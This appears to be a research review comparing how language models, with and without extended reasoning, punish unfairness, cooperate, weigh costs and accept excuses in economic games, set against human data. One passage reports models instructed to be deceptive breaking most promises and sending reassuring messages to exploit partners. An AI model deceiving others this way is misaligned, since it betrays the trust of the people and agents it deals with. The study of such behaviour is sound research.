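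In the ultimatum game, the model names the smallest share of 100 points it would accept. A higher minimum means the model is willing to give up more points to punish an unfair offer, so this figure doesn't measure how often or how severely the model punishes.

All the prompts describe future interaction as uncertain. A self-interested model could therefore have a reason to punish, especially in the second-party game, where a fined partner might behave better next time.

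### Punishment results

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Lowest acceptable offer (out of 100) | Second-party punishment rate | Third-party punishment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
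| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

The result is most consistent in the second-party game, where reasoning models punished less in all five pairs, by 9 to 39 percentage points. In the third-party game, they punished much less in three pairs and slightly more in two.

The rises in third-party punishment are weak evidence on their own. DeepSeek-R1 punished in only five more trials than V3. Li and Shirado mark this difference as significant at the 1% level, but the test they describe gives a p-value of about 0.02, and an exact test, which is better suited to rates this close to 100%, gives about 0.06. Claude's rise of three trials could easily be due to chance. But V3 and Claude already punished at least 95% of the time without reasoning, so this game could show a large decrease in punishment but not a large increase.

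The ultimatum game has no such ceiling, and there DeepSeek's minimum acceptable offer more than doubled. A change that large over 100 trials is very unlikely to be chance. It brought R1 close to typical human behaviour, since people usually refuse offers below about 20% of the sum. Claude's minimum rose by only 2 points, but its answers varied so little that this difference is also statistically clear. Qwen3's minimum clearly fell, while the falls for OpenAI and Google are small enough to be chance.

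In the two models with a thinking switch, turning it on had opposite effects. It cut Qwen3's third-party punishment rate by 41 percentage points and lowered its minimum offer, but slightly raised Claude's figures in both games. Li and Shirado compared separate models in some cases, but that therefore can't be the only reason the results differ between developers. Their results section concludes that the effect of reasoning on punishment "varies across tasks and model architectures", which is a more accurate summary than the abstract.

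Reasoning was generally associated with less punishment. Punishment fell in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the average change was about −21 percentage points in the second-party game and −18 in the third-party game. But five pairs of models are too few to predict how reasoning would affect another model.

In FairMindSim, the third-party experiment by Lei and colleagues, Qwen's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1 punished more than the other DeepSeek model in the experiment, which fits Li and Shirado's result if the other model was an ordinary version of V3.

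### The order of the options

In every game with two options, Li and Shirado listed the cooperative or punishing choice first, as Option A, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A model that tended to choose the first option would seem both cooperative and punitive. If reasoning weakened that tendency, the model would seem to become less cooperative and less punitive.

The order of options can greatly change how often a model cooperates. When Bin Tareaf swapped the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, without changing the wording or the payoffs, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1. Neither model used extended reasoning.

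A habit of picking Option A cannot explain everything Li and Shirado found. GPT-4o chose Option B in 87 of 100 second-party trials, and giving fell in all five pairs in the dictator game, where the model names an amount instead of choosing an option. In the ultimatum game the model also names an amount, but this game provides the weakest evidence that reasoning reduces punishment, with two clear rises and one clear fall. Most of the evidence for a reduction comes from the two games that option order could distort. Repeating those games with the options in random order would take little effort and would settle whether option order explains the reduction.

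### Cooperation fell in every pair

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Points given in the dictator game (out of 100) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
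| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

All 15 comparisons show a fall, but its size varies widely. Qwen3 went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated to begin with, so R1 could not cooperate much less. Li and Shirado suspect that training on competitive tasks makes reasoning models put their own payoff first. They also found that groups with more copies of o1 earned less over repeated rounds.

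Whether a model follows a norm is a poor guide to whether it will enforce one. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or contributed in the public goods game, yet it gave up points to punish the taker in all 100 third-party trials. This makes it a clear exception to the idea that reasoning simply makes models more selfish, which would reduce punishment along with cooperation because both require the player to give up points.

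Li and Shirado also varied reasoning by changing only the prompt, which keeps the model the same. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when they made it write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to review its first answer cut contributions by more than half. Bin Tareaf found an even larger effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation rate by 99 percentage points. Neither Li and Shirado nor Bin Tareaf used this method to study punishment, where it would have been a better test than comparing GPT-4o with o1.

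### Why one game is not enough

GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials as an observer but in only 13% as the injured party. No other non-reasoning model in the experiment had a gap of more than 5 percentage points. People often show the opposite tendency. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, recipients harmed by a selfish split took about twice as many points from the divider as observers did, though this measures how severely they punished, not how often.

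The two games differ in more than who is harmed. In the third-party game B takes points from someone, while in the second-party game the partner fails to give any. The fine cancels B's whole gain in the first case but removes only 30 of the partner's 100 points in the second. The harmed model also has only 50 points left when it decides whether to spend 6 on the fine. Any of these differences might affect GPT-4o's decisions, and Li and Shirado did not vary them separately. Because the other developers' models punished in both games despite the same differences, part of the explanation must be how OpenAI's model responds to them.

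How lenient a model looks depends on the game. In the second-party game, GPT-4o was by far the most lenient of the five non-reasoning models. In the third-party game it was much like the others, and in the ultimatum game it tied with DeepSeek-V3, which punished seven times as often as GPT-4o in the second-party game. The second-party game alone would also suggest that reasoning reduces punishment in every family. FairMindSim ranks ten models by a single third-party game, so its ranking may also depend on the choice of game.

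The 100 trials in each game do not solve this problem, because every trial of a game uses the same prompt. They measure how often a model gives each answer to that prompt, to within about 10 percentage points, but not how much its answers would change if the offence, the fine or the wording were slightly different.

### Newer models and adjustable reasoning

Developers have since replaced all the models that Li and Shirado tested. The closest follow-ups from 2026 vary reasoning in cooperation games, not punishment games, so they give only indirect evidence on whether the punishment results still hold.

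In single-round games, the gap in cooperation between reasoning and non-reasoning models may have closed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. All five of the newer models almost always made the selfish choice. These included Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on and off, and a later non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. An earlier version of Qwen3-30B had always cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma.

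Part of this change comes from the instructions. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points and asked every model except Gemini with reasoning off to reason step by step. With these instructions, even GPT-4o contributed in only about 20% of public goods decisions, compared with 96% in Li and Shirado's version. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that developers now train non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If so, a recent model with reasoning switched off may have learned to act like one that reasons, and paired comparisons will understate the effect of reasoning.

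Other experiments varied reasoning within a single model and found effects ranging from none to very large:

- Affonso found almost no difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version, which cooperated 26.5% of the time.
- Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort in a prisoner's dilemma and told it how similarly the other player reasoned. Its choices were much the same at every level. At the highest level it switched sharply from defecting to cooperating at about 50% similarity, the point at which cooperation begins to pay if similar players make the same choice.
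- *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that written reasoning reduced the cooperation rate of Llama 3.3 70B by 93.1 percentage points in a trust game, while highly capable models often cooperated 100% of the time in simpler games with or without it.

Reasoning seems to make models follow the payoffs more closely, which does not always make them less cooperative. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three older non-reasoning models and three newer reasoning models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one, a wider gap than for the older models. In a second game, where cooperation was always the more profitable choice, the reasoning models cooperated every time and the older models about 60% of the time. De Melo and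 colleagues acknowledge that the two groups also differ in generation, training data and size. When they reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones in the second game, so some of the difference probably comes from training rather than from longer thinking before each move.

Bin Tareaf found similar attention to payoffs in an ultimatum game that paid the responder 40 points for refusing. A responder who refuses a lower offer therefore gains points instead of giving them up to punish the proposer. Of twelve models, only a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 reliably refused offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

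Reasoning models may treat their own payoff as the goal when a prompt gives none. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models with thinking enabled chose between gambles and sure payments largely by expected value, even when not told to. Li and Shirado's prompts also leave the goal open, and a model that defaults to maximizing its points would have little reason to give up 6 of them to fine a stranger. That could explain why Qwen3 punished less with thinking on, though it still punished in 59% of third-party trials. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 always punished.

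A moral instruction can reverse the effect of reasoning. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether a model will give something up to avoid driving over animals. When the prompt included a moral instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over them 4.5% of the time with reasoning on and 94.3% with it off. Without the instruction, models drove over the animals more than 90% of the time even with reasoning on, and turning it off raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Sparing an animal and punishing a cheat both mean giving something up for the sake of a norm, though they are different acts. A model told to uphold fairness might therefore punish more with reasoning on than with it off, even if reasoning makes it punish less when the prompt gives no goal.

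## Do models punish worse offences more, and hold back when punishing is expensive?

People usually punish worse offences more, and punish less when punishing costs them more. Liu and colleagues compared models with people in the third-party game described earlier, where an observer pays to wipe out a divider's earnings. The models punished slight and larger unfairness at almost the same rate, and cost deterred them less than it deterred people. The game offers only one penalty, so it measures how often models punish. Evidence on how models choose the size of a penalty is much scarcer and less consistent.

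Researchers can measure proportionality by how much punishment rises as the violation gets worse and how much it falls as the punisher's cost rises. Punishment here can mean how often a model punishes or how severely, and the results can differ between the two.

### How people respond to unfairness and cost

In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) measured how punishment changes with both the severity of the offence and the cost of punishing. They wanted to know whether people punish free riders in anger, whatever it costs, or weigh the cost as they would when buying anything else. In the experiment, 216 students played five rounds of a public goods game in groups of three, and no two students were grouped together more than once. The cost of taking one dollar from another player varied at random between zero and $1.20.

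The students punished less as punishment became more expensive. On average, they took more than three dollars from each group mate when punishing was free, $1.95 when it cost 5 cents per dollar taken, and $0.49 when it cost 60 cents. Some still punished when taking a dollar cost them $1.20. They also punished group mates more for contributing less. Anderson and Putterman estimate that each group mate would take about a dollar from a student who contributed $5.20 less than the others' average when punishing cost 5 cents per dollar, and half as much when it cost 60 cents.

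Other experiments also find that people punish larger violations more severely. Fehr and Fischbacher's *Social norms and human cooperation* reviews public goods games in which players who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average lost almost 70% of their income to fines, while those within 2 tokens of the average lost very little. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* reports that observers punished extremely unfair splits about four times as heavily as slightly unfair ones (an average of 26.1 against 6.5). In *When resources run short*, observers spent more on punishment with each step towards a more unequal split, from 60–40 to 90–10. They spent about a fifth less when the experiment made them feel short of money, so people consider what they can afford as well as the cost of punishing.

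The human punishment rate is less regular. It stayed flat in Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game, but *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that in 15 small-scale societies it fell as the offer rose from nothing towards half.

### Four models and 1,017 people

Liu and colleagues used six splits of 30 points, from 15–15 to 20–10, and ten costs, from 0 to 9 points. Each participant saw all 60 combinations in random order. For each of the 1,017 people, Liu and colleagues created an agent from each of the four models, with a persona matching that person's age, gender and questionnaire scores.

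All four models punished more often than people did. Liu and colleagues compare the odds of punishing, which are the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing. At an average split and cost, the odds were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If a person would punish one time in three, o3-mini would punish about 85% of the time, GPT-3.5 about 95% and DeepSeek-R1 about 96%. The odds ratio printed for DeepSeek-V3, 8.4, must be wrong, because the coefficient beside it implies a ratio of about 90 million. A coefficient that large usually means the outcome hardly varies, so V3 probably punished nearly every unfair split.

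The models' punishment rates jumped between the 15–15 split and the 16–14 split, then stayed high and nearly flat up to 20–10. People, by contrast, punished more as the split became more unfair. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models follow something close to a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment.

### The same split at two costs

The human slopes can be written as a formula. Liu and colleagues report them per standard deviation, which is about 1.7 points for the recipient's share and 2.9 points for the cost. Converted to single points, they give

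$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + 0.59\,u - 0.28\,k$$

where $p$ is the probability that a person punishes, $u$ is how many points the recipient's share falls short of 15, $k$ is the cost of punishing, and $a$ is that person's general readiness to punish. Each point the recipient loses raises the odds of punishment by about 80%, and each point of cost lowers them by about a quarter. One point of unfairness therefore offsets about two points of cost.

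Suppose a person punishes a 16–14 split one time in three when punishing costs 1 point. If the effects of unfairness and cost simply add, the formula gives the other human rates below. The threshold rule is to punish every unequal split.

| Split | Cost to the observer | Person | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–14 | 1 point | 33% (assumed) | 100% |
| 16–14 | 9 points | 5% | 100% |
| 20–10 | 1 point | 84% | 100% |
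| 20–10 | 9 points | 36% | 100% |

An observer who follows the rule would spend 9 of its 10 points, if punishing required that many, because the recipient got one point less than an even share. Most people would not punish in that case. They would be about as willing to spend 9 points to punish a 20–10 split as 1 point to punish a 16–14 split.

These human figures are approximate. The estimate includes even splits, which people hardly ever punish, so part of the slope may come from the step between a fair split and a slightly unfair one. The increase from 16–14 to 20–10 could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

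Averaging may also make people look more gradual than they are. If one person starts punishing at 17–13 and another at 19–11, the average rises smoothly even though each switches abruptly. Agents built from the same model differ only in persona and chance variation, so they are more likely to switch at the same point. Liu and colleagues' comparison of average rates does not show whether individual people respond gradually or switch abruptly at different points, but their data could, since every participant saw every split.

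### Which models respond to cost

None of the four models responded to cost as strongly as people did. To compare them, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's decisions from the split, the cost and the emotions players reported. They then used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. The score below is the average share of credit that went to cost, scaled down if the effect was inconsistent. A negative score means higher costs discouraged punishment.

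| Player | Type of model | Effect of cost on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | −0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | Non-reasoning | +0.142 |

The two reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two models, and o3-mini's sensitivity was fairly close to people's. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. Strict fairness doesn't easily explain this, because a strict enforcer would ignore the cost. GPT-3.5 also reported unpleasant feelings after even splits, so it may have misunderstood the game.

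DeepSeek-R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning than comparing the OpenAI pair. The DeepSeek result is compatible with Li and Shirado's finding that R1 punished slightly more often than V3 as a third party. Their game fixed the cost of punishing at 6 points, so it did not test how either model would respond to a higher cost.

Liu and colleagues interpret these results as a developmental path from GPT-3.5 through V3 to the reasoning models, similar to how children learn to weigh costs. Four models are thin evidence for that. The scores also divide credit among the factors that predict a model's choices, so the score for cost can be low because the model's reported emotions predict its choices unusually well. In Liu and colleagues' regression, which avoids this problem, cost also generally had a weaker effect on the models than on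 people.

Asking players to report their emotions in every round probably made the models more rigid. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues found that these reports increased punishment of slight unfairness and reduced sensitivity to cost. People got the same request, but most of the models reacted to it more strongly, so the gap between models and people might be smaller without it.

### A second experiment gives a different ranking

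*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same game in a study of how unequal policies affect agents' willingness to help. It compared five models with 54 people. Two of the researchers, Yujia Zhou and Zhen Wu, also worked on Liu and colleagues' experiment, so the two results are not fully independent.

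| Player | Response to unfairness | Response to cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | Punish less as splits become more equal | Punish less as cost rises |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Punish unfair splits and accept fair ones | Partial |
| DeepSeek-V3 | High rate for all unfair splits | Largely ignores cost |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Punishes often, with little distinction between splits | Weak |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Rarely punishes | None apparent |

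Zhou and colleagues conclude that language model agents are sensitive to both the degree of unfairness and the cost, but their descriptions support this for only some of the models. They consider the GPT models the most human-like, but describe even these as applying a threshold between fair and unfair. The most consistent finding about any single model is that DeepSeek-V3 was rigid in both experiments.

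GPT-3.5's average punishment rate was close to the human rate in Zhou and colleagues' game but far above it in Liu and colleagues', where its response to cost was also reversed. The experiments used different prompts, personas and human samples, any of which might explain the different results. Whatever the cause, the inconsistency weakens the idea of a developmental path, because GPT-3.5 is the starting point of that path.

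Model size does not explain the ranking well either. Punishment varied least with the split and the cost in the two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but cost also had little effect on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 was lenient, whereas a much larger and newer Qwen model punished the most in FairMindSim. All the models in these two experiments came out by mid-2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

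### What a yes-or-no choice hides

In both experiments, the observer could take either all of the divider's points or none, so the penalty was least proportionate for the mildest offence. A divider who kept 16 points, 1 more than an even share, would lose 16 times the excess, while one who kept 20, 5 more than an even share, would lose only 4 times the excess. An observer who wanted the penalty to fit the offence would therefore have a good reason to accept the 16–14 split, even while disapproving of it. People may have punished mild unfairness less often partly because they couldn't choose a smaller penalty.

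A model that punishes mild and severe offences equally often may still have a sense of proportion. The observers in Fehr and Fischbacher's dictator game also punished at a flat rate, but they imposed larger fines for worse offences. If a model already punishes nearly every 16–14 split, its rate can barely rise for a 20–10 split, even if the model would rate that split as much worse. The experiments do show that the models imposed a very large penalty for a very small offence when the only alternative was no penalty.

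Models distinguish minor wrongs from serious ones when they judge written cases. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models chose to report crimes such as fraud and burglary more often when the crimes were more serious. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models rank kinds of wrongdoing roughly as people do, but rate unfairness as more serious than people do. Models may therefore distinguish slight offences from serious ones and still consider both bad enough to punish. However, the models gave up nothing by judging written cases, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would give up more to punish a worse offence.

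### When the model chooses the penalty

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, collected 388 short scenarios in which someone breaks an agreement or harms another person. In one, a ruler must decide how to punish a knight who has broken an oath. Models chose a penalty that was harsh, lenient or proportionate to the harm. Among versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, larger models were more likely to choose the proportionate penalty. Versions without that training showed no such trend, so Chan and colleagues think instruction training was crucial.

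The model's preference also depended on how the researchers asked. When the strongest model gave advice in open conversation, it recommended the lenient penalty in 7 of 9 cases. These covered only three scenarios, with three runs each, but they are a reason for caution about the multiple-choice results. The labels are also unreliable. Another language model wrote about three-quarters of the scenarios, and the researchers found errors in 30% of a sample that human reviewers had approved. In half of the reviewers' mistakes, they had wrongly accepted a penalty as lenient.

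Punishing cost the model nothing in those scenarios. Teo's public goods game with Qwen 2.5 is a closer test, because each penalty point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target. Players could assign between 0 and 10 points to every other player, so Teo's estimates, used in an earlier section to show whom the models punish, reflect severity as well as frequency. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the only one that clearly aimed its punishment at low contributors, the penalty rose by about 0.25 points for each token a player withheld.

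If that figure counts the points a player received from the whole group, the player lost 0.75 tokens in fines for each token kept. Keeping a token gained the player only 0.6, because contributing it would have returned 0.4. The largest model's penalties were therefore just heavy enough to make free riding unprofitable on average.

Two problems make the sizes of these penalties uncertain. Teo's software recorded a zero whenever it could not read a model's answer, so the true penalties were probably heavier. If this happened at random to a fifth of the answers, each slope would be a fifth too small but would keep its direction. The slopes also changed a lot when Teo called the penalty a "fee", a "deduction" or simply "points" instead of "punishment", although the payoffs stayed the same.

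The game in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) also lets models decide how many tokens to spend on punishment, but the prompt gives each player the sole objective of maximising its own score. A model that punishes under that instruction may be doing so to raise later contributions and thereby its own score. Both games fix the cost at one token for every three removed, so we can't tell from either whether models, like Anderson and Putterman's students, buy less punishment when the cost rises.

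## Which excuses do models accept?

Models differ widely in which excuses they accept, and only one excuse seems to gain acceptance as models improve. In most model families, newer and larger versions more readily excuse someone for refusing to help a person who has behaved badly. For accident, apology and remorse, researchers have tested few models from each developer and found no clear trend with capability. Lei and colleagues suspect that mid-level models over-punish because they cannot process mitigating factors, but their experiment, unlike those below, included no accident, apology or provocation.

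These experiments put models in different roles, and a model could be harsh in one and lenient in another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model decides whether to cooperate again with a partner who betrayed it. In reputation games and a simulated court appeal, it judges other people's conduct. In one large survey, it predicts how bystanders would react to a violation.

### Refusing to help someone with a bad reputation

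Provocation is the excuse researchers have studied in the most models, using games about reputation. In the donation game, a donor can give up an amount $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$. The recipient cannot reciprocate, but onlookers see the donor's choice and label the donor good or bad, and those labeled good are more likely to receive help later. A donor who refuses to help may be selfish, or may be punishing a recipient who refused to help others, so the onlookers must decide whether the recipient's past conduct excuses the refusal.

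Suppose Ana can help Ben, who has a good reputation, or Carl, who has a bad one because he refused to help someone earlier. Whether onlookers label Ana good or bad depends on which norm they use.

| What Ana does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps Ben | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses Ben | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps Carl | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
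| Refuses Carl | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under image scoring, only the act counts, so every refusal is bad. Ana saves $c$ by refusing Carl, but she loses her good reputation and some of the help she would have received later, so she can lose more than she saves by punishing him. Under both simple standing and stern judging, Ana keeps her good reputation if she refuses Carl. The two norms differ only in whether she also keeps it if she helps him. Under shunning, Ana gets a bad reputation whatever she does with Carl, so bad reputations spread.

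*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models a set of 43,200 cases. Each case described a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient, for example with money or food, and told the model its own earlier opinion of the recipient. The model then labelled the donor good or bad.

When the recipient was good, all the models except Llama 2 7B, a small early model from Meta, generally labelled helping good and refusing bad. When the recipient was bad, most models still labelled helping good, but they disagreed about refusing. Earlier and smaller models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended towards image scoring and labelled the refuser bad. In most families, later and larger models moved towards simple standing and accepted the recipient's bad reputation as an excuse for refusing. GPT-4o was sometimes lenient even without this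 excuse, giving a good label to donors who had refused a good recipient.

Pires and colleagues arranged each family by version and parameter count together, so the trend mixes release generation with size. The trend reverses in one of their cleaner size comparisons, between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, which belong to the same generation of Google's downloadable models. The smaller model fell between image scoring and simple standing, so it accepted the excuse some of the time. The larger one fell between image scoring and shunning, and a refusal is bad under both. The Llama models changed norms from version to version without a steady direction, although the newest, Llama 3.3 70B, excused refusing a bad recipient and was the only model close to stern judging.

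Pires and colleagues simulated what would happen if people relied on these judgements, with everyone in a population using the same norm and copying whichever strategy earned more. When the benefit of cooperating was five times its cost and everyone agreed on reputations, people cooperated about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. The order changed when people formed their own opinions of each other. Llama 3.3's norm then produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's version of image scoring sustained it fairly well. Excusing a refusal works only if onlookers agree on who deserved to be refused. Otherwise, a refusal that one onlooker considers justified looks selfish to another who thinks well of the recipient.

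Instructions can also make models less willing to accept the excuse. When Pires and colleagues told models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, every model tested this way moved towards image scoring, even though simple standing did better in the simulation with shared reputations. Asking models to imagine themselves as the donor had mixed effects. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more willing to excuse refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B moved towards shunning.

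All of those models came out in early 2025 or before. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a three-player public goods game. A player in this game may face one good partner and one bad one. This makes the excuse harder to judge, because withholding a contribution from the bad partner also withholds it from the good one.

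Wei and colleagues first worked out which norms keep cooperation stable. A norm for three players labels a player good or bad in each of 12 situations, defined by the player's own reputation (good or bad), the number of good partners (two, one or none) and whether the player contributes. The most robust norms share five of the 12 labels, a pattern Wei and colleagues summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". When both partners are good, contributing is good and withholding is bad, whatever the player's own reputation, which fixes four labels. The fifth is that a good player who withholds stays good when exactly one partner is bad. The other seven labels can each be good or bad, so $2^7 = 128$ norms fit the pattern.

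When the models received fuller information about reputations, they moved towards withholding as a punishment but did not follow the whole rule. They treated a partner's bad reputation as a reason to refuse, as did most of the later models in the two-player study. However, they did not apply that reason in the way that would best protect cooperation.

### Forgiving a betrayal that nobody explains

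A model loses nothing by labelling Ana, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it risks another loss if it forgives a partner who has just betrayed it. As in Affonso's games, defecting in reply may be self-protection and is not costly punishment.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), models made nearly 32,000 decisions across seven tournaments. They played each other and ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned 0. Each tournament had a fixed probability, between 10% and 75%, that a match would end after each round. The prompt included this probability and an instruction to maximise total score.

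Anthropic's Claude forgave most, OpenAI's model forgave less, and Google's Gemini models forgave least, according to 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say*. Gemini also forgave less when a match was likely to end soon. This makes strategic sense, because forgiving a partner helps only if there are more rounds to come. OpenAI's models instead became more forgiving in the final rounds.

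The ranking rests on one tournament between three small models that are now old, since Claude did not play in the other six. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving and the oldest of the three, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least forgiving and the newest, so the differences could come from the developer or from the generation. In other tournaments, Payne and Alloui-Cros compared older and newer models from OpenAI and Google and found that the newer ones competed better. This doesn't show whether newer models forgive more, because a model can do well by forgiving or by exploiting others.

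Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured forgiveness more directly. They told each model what had happened in the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome, instead of letting a game unfold. They labelled the two options L and R and described the points, but gave the models no goal.

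| Model | Cooperates right after being betrayed | Cooperates after both players defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Near 0% | Near 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 56% |

Claude was as strict as Gemini immediately after a betrayal. The models differed more after both players had defected, when one of them has to cooperate first to restore cooperation. Claude always did so. But when Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds, Claude was the only model that defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had betrayed it in the round before that.

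Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o never cooperated after any kind of defection, while GPT-5, which is newer and reasons at length, readily restarted cooperation after mutual defection. This is some evidence that OpenAI's models have become more forgiving, but it comes from only two models. GPT-5 was less willing to restart cooperation when the prompt gave a higher chance of the game ending after each round.

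The prompt also has a large effect. When Pal and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected nearly all the time, but GPT-5 did not. A ranking of models by forgiveness may therefore hold only for the prompt used in the test.

There is less evidence on model size. *LLMs play prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about 10,000 games among more than 100 models, in which larger models in a series defected less than smaller ones. A model can have a low defection rate because it forgives betrayals or because it rarely defects first, and the overall rate does not distinguish the two. The second explanation fits Affonso's frontier models, which cooperated more than the smaller ones but reacted more sharply to a defection.

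### Accidents and explanations

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies accidental defections in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Each move had a 10% chance of being switched by the software to the other option. The partner saw only the final move, so it could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. In some games the players could send each other messages. Every player was a copy of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, instructed to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive.

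Messages made neutral players more forgiving. After both players had defected, a neutral player went back to cooperating 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. The 95% confidence intervals (5% to 14% and 18% to 27%) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

This is only indirect evidence that the model accepts accident as an excuse. A player can use a message to explain its last move or to announce its next one, and a promise to cooperate may end a feud whether or not an accident started it. Not every feud started by accident. In a game without messages that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe in detail, one player defected on purpose in round 6 to see how its partner would respond. A direct test would show a model the same defection twice, once labelled as a mistake and once as deliberate.

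A player that accepts excuses can also be fooled by false ones. Deceptive players broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1% for neutral players, and used messages to reassure the partners they were exploiting. This gained them little in the two-player game, because their partners stopped cooperating. Deception worked much better in a four-player game where the group had to maintain a shared resource and nobody could exclude an individual cheater. In that game, one deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them.

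Because every player was a copy of the same model, the experiment cannot show whether a more capable model would accept more excuses or better detect false ones.

### Apology and compensation

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models, each playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The researchers told both players the result of the previous round and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. They then showed each player the other's answer and asked for its next move. Points were penalties, so a player who betrayed a cooperating partner received 0 and the partner received 10.

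In a second experiment, a player who apologised could also take on some of the partner's penalty. After a betrayal, taking on 5 points would leave the players even, with 5 each. The table shows how often the betrayed player cooperated in the next round.

| Model | After an apology without compensation (first experiment) | After an apology with compensation (second experiment) | Betrayals followed by compensation |
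|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 43% | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 100% | 29 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 100% | 8 of 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 3% | 30 of 30 |

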